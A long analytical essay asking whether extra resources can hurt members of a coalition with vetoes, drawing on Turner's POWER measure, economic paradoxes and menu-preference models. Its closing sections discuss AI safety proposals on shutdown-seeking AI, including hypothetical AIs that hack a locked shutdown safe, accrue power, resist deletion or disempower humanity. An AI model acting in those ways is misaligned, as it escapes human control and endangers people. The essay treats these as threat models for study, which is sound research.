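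In 1973 two philosophers objected that primary goods aren't neutral between different ways of life. According to Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Thomas Nagel argued that these goods favour individualistic aims over aims that depend on people's relationships with one another. Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* that someone who turned out to be a socialist couldn't accept a society based on preferring more wealth to less.

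Rawls had already allowed that some people might not want more of these goods "for religious or other reasons". He thought it rational to ask for a larger share behind the veil anyway, because nobody would be compelled to accept it afterwards. This answer works reasonably well for a hermit who wants to live simply and doesn't mind how others live. It works much less well for Schwartz's socialist, who objects to an outcome that everyone shares. She can turn down her own share of the wealth but still has to live in a society organised around acquiring it.

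Allen Buchanan defended the primary goods differently. He argued that people can be wrong about how to live, so it makes sense for anyone to want freedom and wealth that would be useful if they changed their mind. Kis replied with the example of an ascetic who thinks he should give away everything he doesn't need to survive. The ascetic might become a hedonist in old age, but saving for that possibility would mean failing to do what he now believes is right.

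Will Kymlicka argued that the primary goods aren't biased just because communal ways of life take more resources when few people choose them, and that supporters who can't persuade enough people to join have no claim to extra resources. Kis thinks this misdescribes how people come to leave such arrangements. He imagines a community whose members give their surplus to whoever is short that year. Some members start selling part of their surplus on the market, each expecting everyone else to keep giving. So many do this that the gifts stop, and anyone who runs short has to borrow. Nobody chose to replace the community with a market, and even households that never sold anything have lost their safety net.

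## How can a coalition's power be measured?

A number for how much a coalition can do would help us compare its position before and after it acquires something. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposed one for a single agent whose goal we don't know. The agent moves between states, and a reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives at every time step it spends there. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

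The optimal value, V*_R(s, γ), is the discounted total reward the agent gets if it starts in state s and acts as well as possible for reward function R. The average of this over a distribution of reward functions is the average optimal value of s. Intuitively, you are in a powerful position if you could do well there whatever you wanted.

The average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. It also usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent adds up rewards over an ever longer future. Turner and colleagues corrected both faults and called the result POWER:

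POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the future. A reward of 1 at every future step has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this back into 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it will settle in the better of the two, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. If it can visit the second state but can't stay, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent, which cares only about the next step, and close to 0.58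 for a very patient one. In general, an agent that can reach and keep any of n states has POWER n/(n + 1), so each extra state adds less than the one before.

These values depend on the distribution over reward functions. If its only reward function gives 1 at the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compared a distribution with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose the options at one position include a copy of every option at another, with the states relabelled. For any distribution that gives more POWER to the position with fewer options, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that gives more POWER to the other position. Across all the rearrangements, the position with more options therefore has the greater POWER at least as often as it has the lesser.

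*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises two objections to this kind of counting. First, suppose we replace the state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep. Most rearrangements now favour going to Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but then counting states no longer tells us much about what agents will want. Second, an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. This matters a great deal for a coalition, because its members already have particular goals.

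### What an average leaves out

For a coalition with a fixed list of members, we can replace the distribution of reward functions with that list and average the utility each member could attain if the others let it decide everything. Suppose an acquisition changes these utilities from (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). The average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, but the most the third member can get falls by half. That member has good reason to veto the acquisition, unless it was getting 0.3 or less without it.

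The average can also rise when most members lose. A change from (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5, 1) raises the average from 0.6 to 0.67, because the one gain is larger than the two losses combined. Similarly, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

Giving the third member more weight would reveal its loss in the first example, but a different change could then hurt another member without our noticing. To catch every such loss, we would have to check every possible weighting, including those that put all the weight on one member, so we might as well list the members' utilities separately.

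### Keeping the members separate

That list is the vector of individually attainable utilities, (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ). (Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a similar idea to penalise an agent for changing its ability to complete other tasks.) The other candidate is the jointly attainable set, J.

If J′ and v′ are the set and the vector after an acquisition, then

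J ⊆ J′ implies vᵢ ≤ vᵢ′ for every member i, which implies Σwᵢvᵢ ≤ Σwᵢvᵢ′ for all non-negative weights w.

The first implication holds because every old combination is still available, including the one that was best for member i. The second follows from multiplying each member's inequality by its weight and adding the results.

The first implication doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose two members share a machine that can run either member's job at full speed, for utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), or both jobs at once with a small loss, for (0.9, 0.9). They could trade it for a faster machine that runs only one job, for (1.5, 0) or (0, 1.5). Each member's individually attainable utility rises from 1 to 1.5, so the vector improves for both, but they lose the (0.9, 0.9) compromise. If they toss a coin for the new machine, each expects only 0.75, and no other lottery can give both more than that because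 their expected utilities always add up to 1.5.

POWER would rate this trade as an improvement because it lets every goal have its own best policy before it takes the average. A coalition has to choose one policy for everyone. The average of the two members' maximum utilities rises from 1 to 1.5, while the highest average that any single policy can achieve falls from 0.9 to 0.75. (For the members who share a thermostat, a better system raises the average of the maxima from 2 to 10 and leaves the best joint average at zero.)

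Requiring the new set to include the old one is a demanding test, though. A coalition would fail it by losing the ability to give every member nothing, even though that loss would leave no member worse off. A more sensible test is whether, for each old combination, some new one gives every member at least as much. By the same argument as before, this still guarantees that no member's individually attainable utility falls.

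If the coalition can randomise, this can also be checked numerically. By a standard result about convex sets, the coalition passes exactly when, for every non-negative weighting, the highest weighted total that a single policy can reach doesn't fall. Equal weights are enough to reject the faster machine.

### Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents

An outside observer who doesn't know the members' goals can't calculate either of these measures. Tarsney considers whether such an observer could still rank every position by power. He requires that an agent with randomly drawn goals be more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, and equally likely to choose either if they tie. His Proposition 5 is that no complete ranking meets this requirement for every distribution of goals that satisfies his conditions, which include symmetry between outcomes.

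His proof works for three or more outcomes, and this example uses four pizzas: pepperoni, mushroom, cheese and anchovy. One kitchen lets a customer rule out one pizza, then sends her one of the other three at random. Another kitchen sends the pizza she names half the time, and each of the other three a sixth of the time.

An easy-to-please customer likes every pizza except one, with utility 0 for that pizza and 1 for each of the others. The kitchen that lets her strike a pizza off the menu is worth 1 to her, and the kitchen that favours her choice is worth 5/6. For a hard-to-please customer, who has utility 1 for one pizza and 0 for the rest, the first kitchen is worth 1/3 and the second is worth 1/2. In general, a customer prefers to strike a pizza off the menu exactly when her second and third choices are together worth more than her first and last.

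If nearly all the agents we might meet are easy to please, nearly all of them will choose the kitchen that lets them avoid something, whereas if nearly all are hard to please, nearly all will choose the other one. Both distributions can treat the four pizzas symmetrically, so a ranking that puts either kitchen first will be wrong for one of the distributions, and a ranking that ties them will be wrong for both.

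Some natural measures give the two kitchens the same score. If we draw utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both kitchens have an average value of 0.6. Tarsney also considers taking the highest probability with which the agent can get an outcome in a given set, and averaging it over every set of outcomes. That average is about 0.65 for each kitchen.

We can avoid this problem for a coalition if we know what its members want, but they may still disagree about which kind of power to acquire. Suppose one member dislikes only anchovy and the other likes only pepperoni. At the first kitchen, both would be happy to strike off anchovy, which gives them utilities of 1 and 1/3 respectively. At the second, both would be happy to ask for pepperoni, which gives them 5/6 and 1/2. The member who dislikes anchovy would therefore rather phone the first kitchen and the other would rather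 phone the second, even though they agree on how to use each one.

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could get close to absolute power. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery that any other position would offer. A coalition with absolute power would therefore have the largest possible jointly attainable set, so its members would have no disputes about which kind of power to get, though they could still disagree about how to use it.

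### When the others have strategies of their own

So far, each member's power has been what it could achieve if the others stood aside. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, tried to define power for players who act separately and may want different things. Turner had first thought of power as the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts, but this seemed wrong to him. They settled on holding the other players' strategies fixed, whatever those are, and asking how well player i could do in response:

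POWER(i, σ) = E[maximum over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here tᵢ is player i's randomly drawn goal, aᵢ is its action, and σ₋ᵢ is the list of the other players' strategies. The function fᵢ gives player i's expected reward.

Their main result is about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because each player's POWER is at least as large as its expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to c. POWER equals expected reward for every player only if all of them are already responding as well as possible to one another.

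A coin game shows how the sum can exceed c. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player gets the point, but the second could take it by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although there is only one point to win. If both choose sides at random, neither can expect more than half a point, and the total falls to 1.

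midco and TurnTrout conjecture that gaining POWER tends to cost other players some of theirs, even in games where the rewards don't add up to a constant. They had proved only the constant-sum case. At the other extreme are games in which all players receive the same reward. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up post, points out that whatever is best for one player in such a game is best for all of them at once.

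In the comments on the original post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is higher when everyone plays badly, and suggested counting only each player's share of it as "useful power". Turner replied that players who make fewer mistakes do leave one another fewer openings. That seems true of each player separately, but it doesn't make the total meaningful. Adding the players' POWER in the coin game counts the same point twice, just as adding individually attainable utilities would count the faster machine twice.

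Under this definition, calling a member of a coalition powerful assumes something about how the other members will act. If the others do whatever it wants, its power is its individually attainable utility. If they veto everything it proposes, it gets only what the status quo gives it. Most real coalitions are somewhere between the two, and we can't tell where from the coalition's resources alone.

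A later copy of Stavrianos's post opens with a warning against treating reward functions as goals. Turner now thinks reward shapes an AI system during training but isn't necessarily what the system ends up wanting. The mathematics works just as well if R represents what a member actually values, but reading the reward function isn't enough to find out what that is.

### Counting the goals someone can attain

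Some recent measures express power in bits. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a person who can choose any one of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits of power, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a general formula from a list of axioms:

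I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and the sum runs over all their possible goals.

An older measure, called empowerment, doesn't depend on goals. It is the most information that a person's actions can transmit to future states of the world. If each action has a certain outcome, this equals log₂ of the number of futures the person can bring about. Suppose a pizzeria lets you choose among 1,024 box colours but always sends plain cheese pizza. You have 10 bits of empowerment there, compared with about 1.6 at a pizzeria that offers three pizzas in a plain box.

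*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that anyone who can reliably attain many distinct goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that a person can have any amount of empowerment and attain nothing they want. Goal revelation, a measure that lies between these two, is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. It is also a poor substitute for attainment. If a kitchen always swaps pepperoni and mushroom orders, an observer who knows about the swap can tell what each customer wanted, but no customer gets it. In simulations of random environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

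Even after measuring how attainable each goal is, we still have to decide how to combine the goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula favours reliability, so a person gains power when some of their chance of attaining a less attainable goal moves to a more attainable one. With ζ = 2, the value they prefer, changing (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) raises a person's power from 0.11 bits to 0.77. This is reasonable if the three numbers are one person's chances of attaining three goals, because the person can pursue one of the first two and drop the third.

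For several people, Heitzig and Potham use a different formula:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with ξ greater than 0,

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose the same three numbers belong to three people with one goal each. (This is a simplification, since Heitzig and Potham give everyone many possible goals.) With ξ = 1, the change now lowers total power from about −3.1 bits to −3.8. The same numbers count as a gain for one person with three goals and a loss for three people with one goal each. Members with vetoes are more like the three people, because a member can't console itself with another member's success.

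Even this formula is more permissive than a veto. With ξ = 2, if four people have one bit each and one of them drops to zero, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss. In a group of five, a large enough gain to the other four can. Under the unanimity rule, the person who lost out could refuse the change no matter how many others gained.

Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also define a group's collective power by how well it can attain collective goals. That would come closer to measuring what a coalition can do with a single policy. But it would require first specifying the group's collective goals, and members who want conflicting things may not share any.

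## What must be true of the world for extra resources to harm no one?

No member's individually attainable utility falls when a coalition gains options and loses none. But a coalition usually acquires money, servers or land, and these add options without removing any only if the coalition can still act as though it had never acquired them. Whether it can depends on the world as well as on the coalition.

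### Throwing things away

Economists call the missing assumption free disposal, meaning that one can discard any amount of a good without giving up anything else. Border's *Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie Model* gives the usual formal version, in which every plan that uses up goods and produces nothing is possible.

Let r be the coalition's resources and A(r) the set of outcomes it can bring about with them. Suppose r′ contains at least as much of every resource as r. With free disposal, the coalition can throw away the difference and carry out any plan it could have carried out with r. So A(r′) contains A(r), and the best achievable outcome for each member is at least as good as before.

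The same conclusion follows from an assumption about the agent's goals instead of its circumstances. Preferences are monotone if having more of every good makes the agent better off, and strongly monotone if having more of any one good does. *Lecture 8*, a set of graduate notes on consumer theory, shows that if an agent's preferences are monotone and continuous, having more of some goods and no less of the others never makes it worse off, so it doesn't need to throw anything away.

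Free disposal protects members whose preferences aren't monotone. Suppose a member wants exactly three mushrooms on a pizza and loses one unit of utility for each mushroom too many or too few. If it has to use all ten mushrooms in the box, its utility is −7. If it can throw seven away, its utility is 0, the same as with a box of three.

Local non-satiation is weaker than monotonicity. It requires only that, whatever the agent has, some arbitrarily small change would make it better off. At fixed prices, this guarantees that extra money helps, because the agent can now afford something slightly better than what it chose before. But local non-satiation doesn't guarantee that more of everything helps. Suppose a member's utility is the number of dollars it has minus the number of boxes in the hall. Another dollar always makes it better off, but a delivery of one dollar and ten boxes leaves it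 nine units worse off if nobody can remove the boxes.

*How to Discard Free Disposability* proves, without assuming either monotone preferences or free disposal, that a competitive market has an equilibrium. This means that prices can balance supply and demand, but the member with the boxes in its hall could still be worse off.

Disposal is also harder for a coalition because its members must decide jointly. Suppose they accept a free piano, thinking they can always give it away, and it fills the space where one of them keeps a bicycle. If another member likes playing the piano, that member will veto giving it away. The coalition can still return to the old arrangement, but only if every member agrees. The cyclist should have insisted on terms for getting rid of the piano before agreeing to take it.

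### Getting, keeping and discarding

Getting resources usually means giving something up, and the loss may fall on one member. Suppose the gardener and the cataloguer can earn $300 by working on Saturday, the only day they can water the garden. If they work, the plants may die, which would harm the gardener but not the cataloguer.

Other costs come later. Suppose someone offers the prime searcher and the weather forecaster 20 old servers for free. The servers are fast enough to search for primes but too slow to forecast the weather. Collecting them costs $200, storing them costs $50 a month, and a recycler charges $300 to take them away. If the members get rid of the servers after two months, they will have spent $600. The forecaster therefore has a reason to veto the servers unless the prime searcher pays all the bills.

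Sometimes disposal is so expensive that a product has a negative price. Operators of large power plants may pay customers to take surplus electricity because shutting down and restarting would cost more. A product can also become a burden over time. *Goods and Bads* (Turvey, 2000) describes how horse manure in nineteenth-century London almost ceased to be an economic good. Economic growth had made the time people spent carting it more valuable.

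Considering options can reduce an agent's payoff even when the options take up no space. Suppose each option is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, so that the best of n is again worth n/(n + 1) on average, but examining each one subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. Examining six gives an expected net value of 0.74, the highest possible if the agent fixes the number in advance. Examining 20 gives only 0.55.

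An agent that can stop after considering six options loses nothing by having 14 more. A coalition whose members have vetoes may find it harder to stop, because if any member can make proposals, the others have to read each one to check that it won't hurt them. Vetoing everything unread would also block proposals that would help them. Since checking takes time, a member with an urgent goal has a reason to oppose a longer list.

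### Losing the power to refuse

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that wealth, strength and skill can be disadvantages in bargaining. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer can't simply say that $16,000 is his limit. Instead, he makes a binding bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would pay over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the seller will accept.

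Now suppose a lawyer finds a way for the buyer to cancel the bet for free, and the seller hears about it. The buyer has gained an option and can still do everything he could do before. But he may end up paying as much as $4,000 more, because the seller no longer believes $16,000 is the most he will offer.

If the buyer is a coalition, its members may disagree about the escape route. A member who mainly wants to save money would veto it, but one who wants the house at almost any price might welcome it, because the seller may also have made a binding commitment, say to accept no less than $19,000, and Schelling points out that there is then no sale.

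### Growing poorer by growing more

Bhagwati (1958) showed in *Immiserizing Growth* that a country can become poorer by producing more. If it sells enough of a product to affect the world price, extra output can lower that price so much that the country's real income falls.

Suppose two mushroom growers sell to the same buyers and want only money. The price of a crate is $18 minus 8 cents for every crate they sell between them. At first, each has 50 crates, so the price is $10 and each earns $500. Then a better method gives each 75 crates. If both sell everything, the price falls to $6 and each earns only $450. Neither can do better by holding some back while the other sells all 75. Selling 74 crates, for example, would raise the price to $6.08 and bring in $449.92.

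Bhagwati's general condition comes from a model with two countries and two goods, in which only one country grows. He first asked how much the price of its imports, measured in exports, would have to rise to cancel the benefit of growth. If the country would still want more imports at that price than foreigners would supply, the price has to rise further and the country ends up worse off. This happens when

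γ + (C/M)ε + (Y/M)σ + r < 0.

Here C, Y and M are the amounts of the imported good that the country consumes, produces and imports. The numbers ε and σ measure how strongly its consumers and producers respond to that good's price. The number γ is the effect of growth on home production at unchanged prices, and r measures how foreign supply responds to a higher price.

Since ε and σ are positive, the sum can be negative only if γ or r is. A negative γ means that growth reduces home production of the imported good, and a negative r means that foreigners supply less of that good when its price rises. In the growers' case r is negative, because buyers spend less in total when the growers must give more mushrooms for each dollar.

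Growth can't hurt a country that follows the best possible policy both before and after it grows, as Bhagwati showed in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (1969). For a country that can affect world prices, that policy is a tariff that restricts trade. The growers could similarly agree on their total sales. They would earn the most by selling 112.5 crates in total at $9 a crate, which would give each grower $506.25, slightly more than they earned before the better method. So extra resources may hurt members who sell separately, but a coalition can prevent this by planning all its sales together.

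The same work describes Harry Johnson's case, in which growth can leave a country worse off even though nobody outside it reacts. The country is too small to affect world prices, but its tariff leads it to produce things it could import more cheaply. If growth expands the protected industry, the extra waste can outweigh the gain. A coalition could have this problem if a member who benefits from an outdated rule vetoes any change to it.

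### A gift that makes the receiver poorer

A country can also lose by accepting a gift. Economists came to this puzzle, now called the transfer paradox, through a 1920s debate about Germany's reparations after the First World War. *The Transfer Paradox* (Kang and Rasmusen, 2016) gives an example with three countries that trade apples and butter. For each unit of butter, the giver always eats one apple, the receiver two and the third country four. The giver and the third country start with 100 apples each, and the receiver starts with 100 units of butter. The giver then sends the receiver 20 apples.

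| Consumption | Giver | Receiver | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples before the gift | 33⅓ | 100 | 66⅔ |
| Butter before the gift | 33⅓ | 50 | 16⅔ |
| Apples after the gift | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Butter after the gift | 40 | 40 | 20 |

After the gift, the giver is poorer and wants less butter. The receiver wants more, but not enough to make up the difference, so the price of butter starts to fall. The falling price hurts the receiver, which sells butter, and makes the third country richer. Since the third country wants so many apples, it then sells fewer of them. Butter ends up costing one apple instead of two.

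The receiver ends up with less of both goods, so if it were a coalition of one member who cared only about apples and another who cared only about butter, both would want to refuse the gift. Accepting the apples and destroying them would be even worse, leaving the receiver with about 16 apples and 8 units of butter, because the giver would still be poorer and so butter would be even cheaper. Free disposal therefore doesn't help once the giver has given up the apples.

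With only two countries, the paradox needs more unusual conditions. Kang and Rasmusen explain that either the gift must shift the market from one equilibrium to another, or the market must start at an unstable equilibrium, where a higher price for a good increases total demand for it. *The transfer problem* (Balasko, 2014) extends the link between the paradox and instability from two goods to any number, using a more general condition.

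Kang and Rasmusen also warn against treating the paradox as a kind of immiserizing growth. Growth lowers the price of an export by increasing its supply. A gift doesn't add to the supply, and its effect depends on how differently the countries change what they buy as they become richer or poorer.

### Why the old outcome disappears

In the house sale and in the gift, an acquisition changes what other people do. If the coalition has resources r and takes action a, and everyone else responds to those resources with b(r), the outcome is f(a, b(r)). After an acquisition changes its resources to r′, the same action leads to f(a, b(r′)), which may be different. The coalition can still take all its old actions, but some of the old outcomes may be out of reach. The proof that more options are never worse assumes that all the old outcomes are still available.

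An extra resource can harm the coalition if other people react to the coalition having it, and not just to how the coalition uses it. The growers' buyers respond to the number of crates for sale, so leaving some in the barn restores the price. But if buyers learn about the full barn and wait for a discount, leaving the crates there won't help. Similarly, Schelling notes that a government unable to collect taxes may receive aid that others would withhold if it could pay its own way. If that government gains revenue, it can't keep the aid just by leaving the money unspent.

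Tarsney thinks such drawbacks could make his results less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power usually carries large risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He expects the results to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. But a coalition that starts weak may have to provoke stronger rivals before it reaches that position.

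### Counting the costs

A defender of the usual argument can reply that these examples all leave out part of what was offered. The forecaster was offered servers along with bills, and the buyer was offered an escape route along with a tougher seller. If we include every cost and reaction in the description of the new options, the claim is only that members won't object to a net gain.

This reply is correct, but it means we have to check separately for each member whether an acquisition qualifies, rather than relying on the word "resource". The Saturday job is a net gain for the gardener if someone will water the plants for $50 and the coalition will pay for it out of the $300. It's a loss if nobody is available, or if the gardener cares about tending the plants in person. For larger acquisitions, we also need to know how buyers, rivals and donors will respond. The claim is therefore easiest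 to defend for a small windfall that no outsider notices, and harder to defend for anything large enough to change prices or alarm a rival.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the resource costs no member anything it values | Saturday's work leaves the garden dry | The gardener |
| Keeping and discarding it are free | The servers bring storage and recycling bills | The forecaster |
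| Members can ignore extra options | They have to check every proposal | The member with the most urgent goal |
| A new option doesn't undermine a commitment | The seller learns that the buyer can cancel the bet | The member who wants to save money |
| The coalition controls how it uses the resource | The growers sell separately and the price collapses | Both growers |
| Outsiders don't react to the acquisition itself | The gift of apples makes butter cheaper | Both the apple member and the butter member |

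## Which goals are set back when the agent acquires resources?

Suppose someone offers the coalition 20 fast servers that are free to store and recycle, and no outsider cares who has them. None of the drawbacks discussed so far applies. Depending on what they want, some members may still have no use for the servers, and others may object to them.

### Members who already have enough

Once the coalition has enough of a resource to water the garden and catalogue the library, more of it helps neither the gardener nor the cataloguer. Neither has a reason to object, so under the unanimity rule a member whose goal is fully satisfied lets the coalition acquire more but doesn't push for it.

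Uncertainty can give such a member a slight interest in growth, as it did for the agent that kept recounting its 32 paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, imagine an AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips and, after making a million, is 99.999 percent sure that it has enough. They worry that it could keep using resources to become more certain until it competes with people for them.

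By then, though, certainty would raise the AI's chance of success by only 0.001 percentage points. It would still vote for resources it could get without risk, but against any expansion that put its paperclips at more than about a 1 in 100,000 risk. A deadline can remove even this small reason to acquire resources. An AI that wanted a thousand paperclips before 2024 can no longer affect whether it got them, unless it is unsure what year it is.

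### Members who lose

Other members have goals that concern the coalition itself. Suppose an austere member's utility is minus the number of machines the coalition owns. Twenty free servers lower its utility by 20, however useful they are to everyone else. If it had sole control, it could throw them away and be no worse off than before. But the forecaster now uses the servers and can veto throwing them away. Throwing them away also won't help if the austere member objects to the coalition ever having accepted them, perhaps because it had promised to refuse gifts.

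A member that wants the coalition to have little impact on the world may care more about how the coalition uses resources than whether it owns them. It could accept the coalition acquiring money and keeping it in the bank, but object to spending it on paving a meadow.

A member can also object to the coalition's abilities themselves. Turner's penalty applied when an agent changed its ability to complete other tasks. It produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds, even when the other tasks were random, and later in more complex simulations. Gaining an ability also counts as a change, so a member whose goal was to avoid such changes would object to new options even if the coalition never used them.

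Some members want another agent to have the resource. Suppose one of them wants the village school to own a field. If the field would otherwise go to the school, the coalition sets back this member's goal by taking it. If the field would otherwise go to a developer, the member would like the coalition to take it and give it to the school. Its vote then depends on whether it trusts the other members to approve the gift.

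These goals also affect how we measure power, so whether being switched off counts as a loss of power depends on which goals we include. In Turner and colleagues' extreme case, the only goal counted is to end up in a dead end such as shutdown, and that dead end then has the highest possible POWER. A mixture of goals can also change the ranking. Suppose a coalition of ten can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop, where it can make clocks or toys forever but can never switch itself off. Each member gets 1 per step if the coalition does what that member wants, and 0 otherwise. If three members want to be off and seven want clocks or toys, averaging over the members gives the off state a POWER of 0.3 and the workshop 0.7. If seven want to be off and three want clocks or toys, the off state has 0.7 and the workshop 0.3.

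### When a longer menu is worse

Economists have studied similar disagreements about options by asking how people rank menus. A person chooses a menu now and will choose one item from it later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it:

if A contains B, then A is at least as good as B.

Kreps also allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either one alone. Someone who already knew which item she would want would not strictly prefer the combined menu to both, because its best item is already on one of them. Kreps proved that people with such preferences behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes.

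Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, replaced his assumption with one they call Set Betweenness:

if A is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as A and B combined, which is at least as good as B.

Adding items can now make a menu worse. Their example is a person who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would like to eat a vegetarian meal, but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. Together with three more standard axioms, Set Betweenness implies that she values a menu A at

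U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the items in A. The function u ranks the items when there is nothing to tempt her, and v measures how tempting they are.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 0 for the vegetarian meal and 3 for the hamburger. If both are on the menu, she orders the vegetarian meal, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3. But resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3, so the menu is worth only 7 to her. The table compares her with an undecided diner of the kind Kreps had in mind, who is equally likely to want either dish and gets 10 from the one she wants and 4 from the other.

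| Menu | Undecided diner | Tempted diner |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian meal only | 7 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 7 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 7 |

If the hamburger's temptation value were 8, the tempted diner would give in and eat it. The longer menu would then be worth 12 − 8 = 4 to her, no more than the hamburger alone.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's model so that the same person can want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), they argued that Set Betweenness rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer had already mentioned one: if temptations add up, a menu with salad, cake and ice cream may be worse than a menu with salad and only one of the desserts.

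An older model by Robert Strotz treats a person as a series of selves with different preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer note that a change is clearly an improvement in that model only if it makes all the selves better off, so removing an option is never clearly an improvement. The selves are close to a coalition whose members each have a veto. The lunchtime self would veto taking the hamburger off the menu, and the morning self would veto putting it on, so the menu stays as it is. In Gul and Pesendorfer's own model, the diner has a single set of preferences and is better off without the hamburger.

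A member of a coalition could therefore prefer fewer options because it expects the others to choose something it dislikes, or because an extra option is a burden to that member even if nobody takes it. A veto over how the coalition uses its options protects a member only from the first problem.

### Does wanting to be switched off mean wanting fewer resources?

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such an AI, its designers might lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off before it harmed anyone.

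The goal of shutting down is expected to produce less hoarding than most goals. An AI that has shut down can't use more resources to make sure it has succeeded. An AI with this goal also can't be fooled into thinking it has succeeded, as the paperclip maker can, because if it is still thinking, it knows it hasn't shut down.

But the proposal works by preventing the AI from shutting itself down for a while, and resources might help it achieve shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that an agent with this goal "may yet accrue power" while it is unable to shut itself down, possibly in order to become able to. It might make large changes to the world so that its plan couldn't fail, or first create other powerful AI systems to make sure that it had really shut down.

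Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that fears it will get only one attempt to shut itself down, and therefore disempowers humanity before trying. They reply that people might stop it from taking power, so it would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutting down straight away. People who noticed what it was doing could also let it shut down. This is a good reply if the AI wants only what people are willing to give it, but it is less reassuring about some other versions of the goal they mention. An AI that wants to shut down temporarily might first set up defences so that nobody could delete it while it was off. One that regards every copy of itself as part of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived.

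Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. An agent willing to give up something it values to have the button pressed has a use for resources.

So a member that wants the coalition switched off may want the same resources as the prime searcher. Suppose its shutdown plan has a 90 percent chance of working, and better tools would raise that to 99 percent. If it expects to use the tools for this plan, it will vote to acquire them, while the austere member will vote against them. The austere member would throw the tools out even if it had sole control of them, whereas the member that wants shutdown would use them. Wanting to be switched off is unusual, but only the austere member's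 goal disvalues resources. If the other members would use the tools to keep the coalition running, though, the member that wants shutdown should veto acquiring them.

### How rare are these goals?

One argument that such goals are rare relies on counting, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops at a final screen, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. If we assigned rewards to these situations arbitrarily, most assignments would favour staying alive, though few would resemble the game's real scoring. Similarly, if being shut down is one of a thousand possible final states and a goal rewards just one of them, only one of the thousand ways to place that reward favours being shut down.

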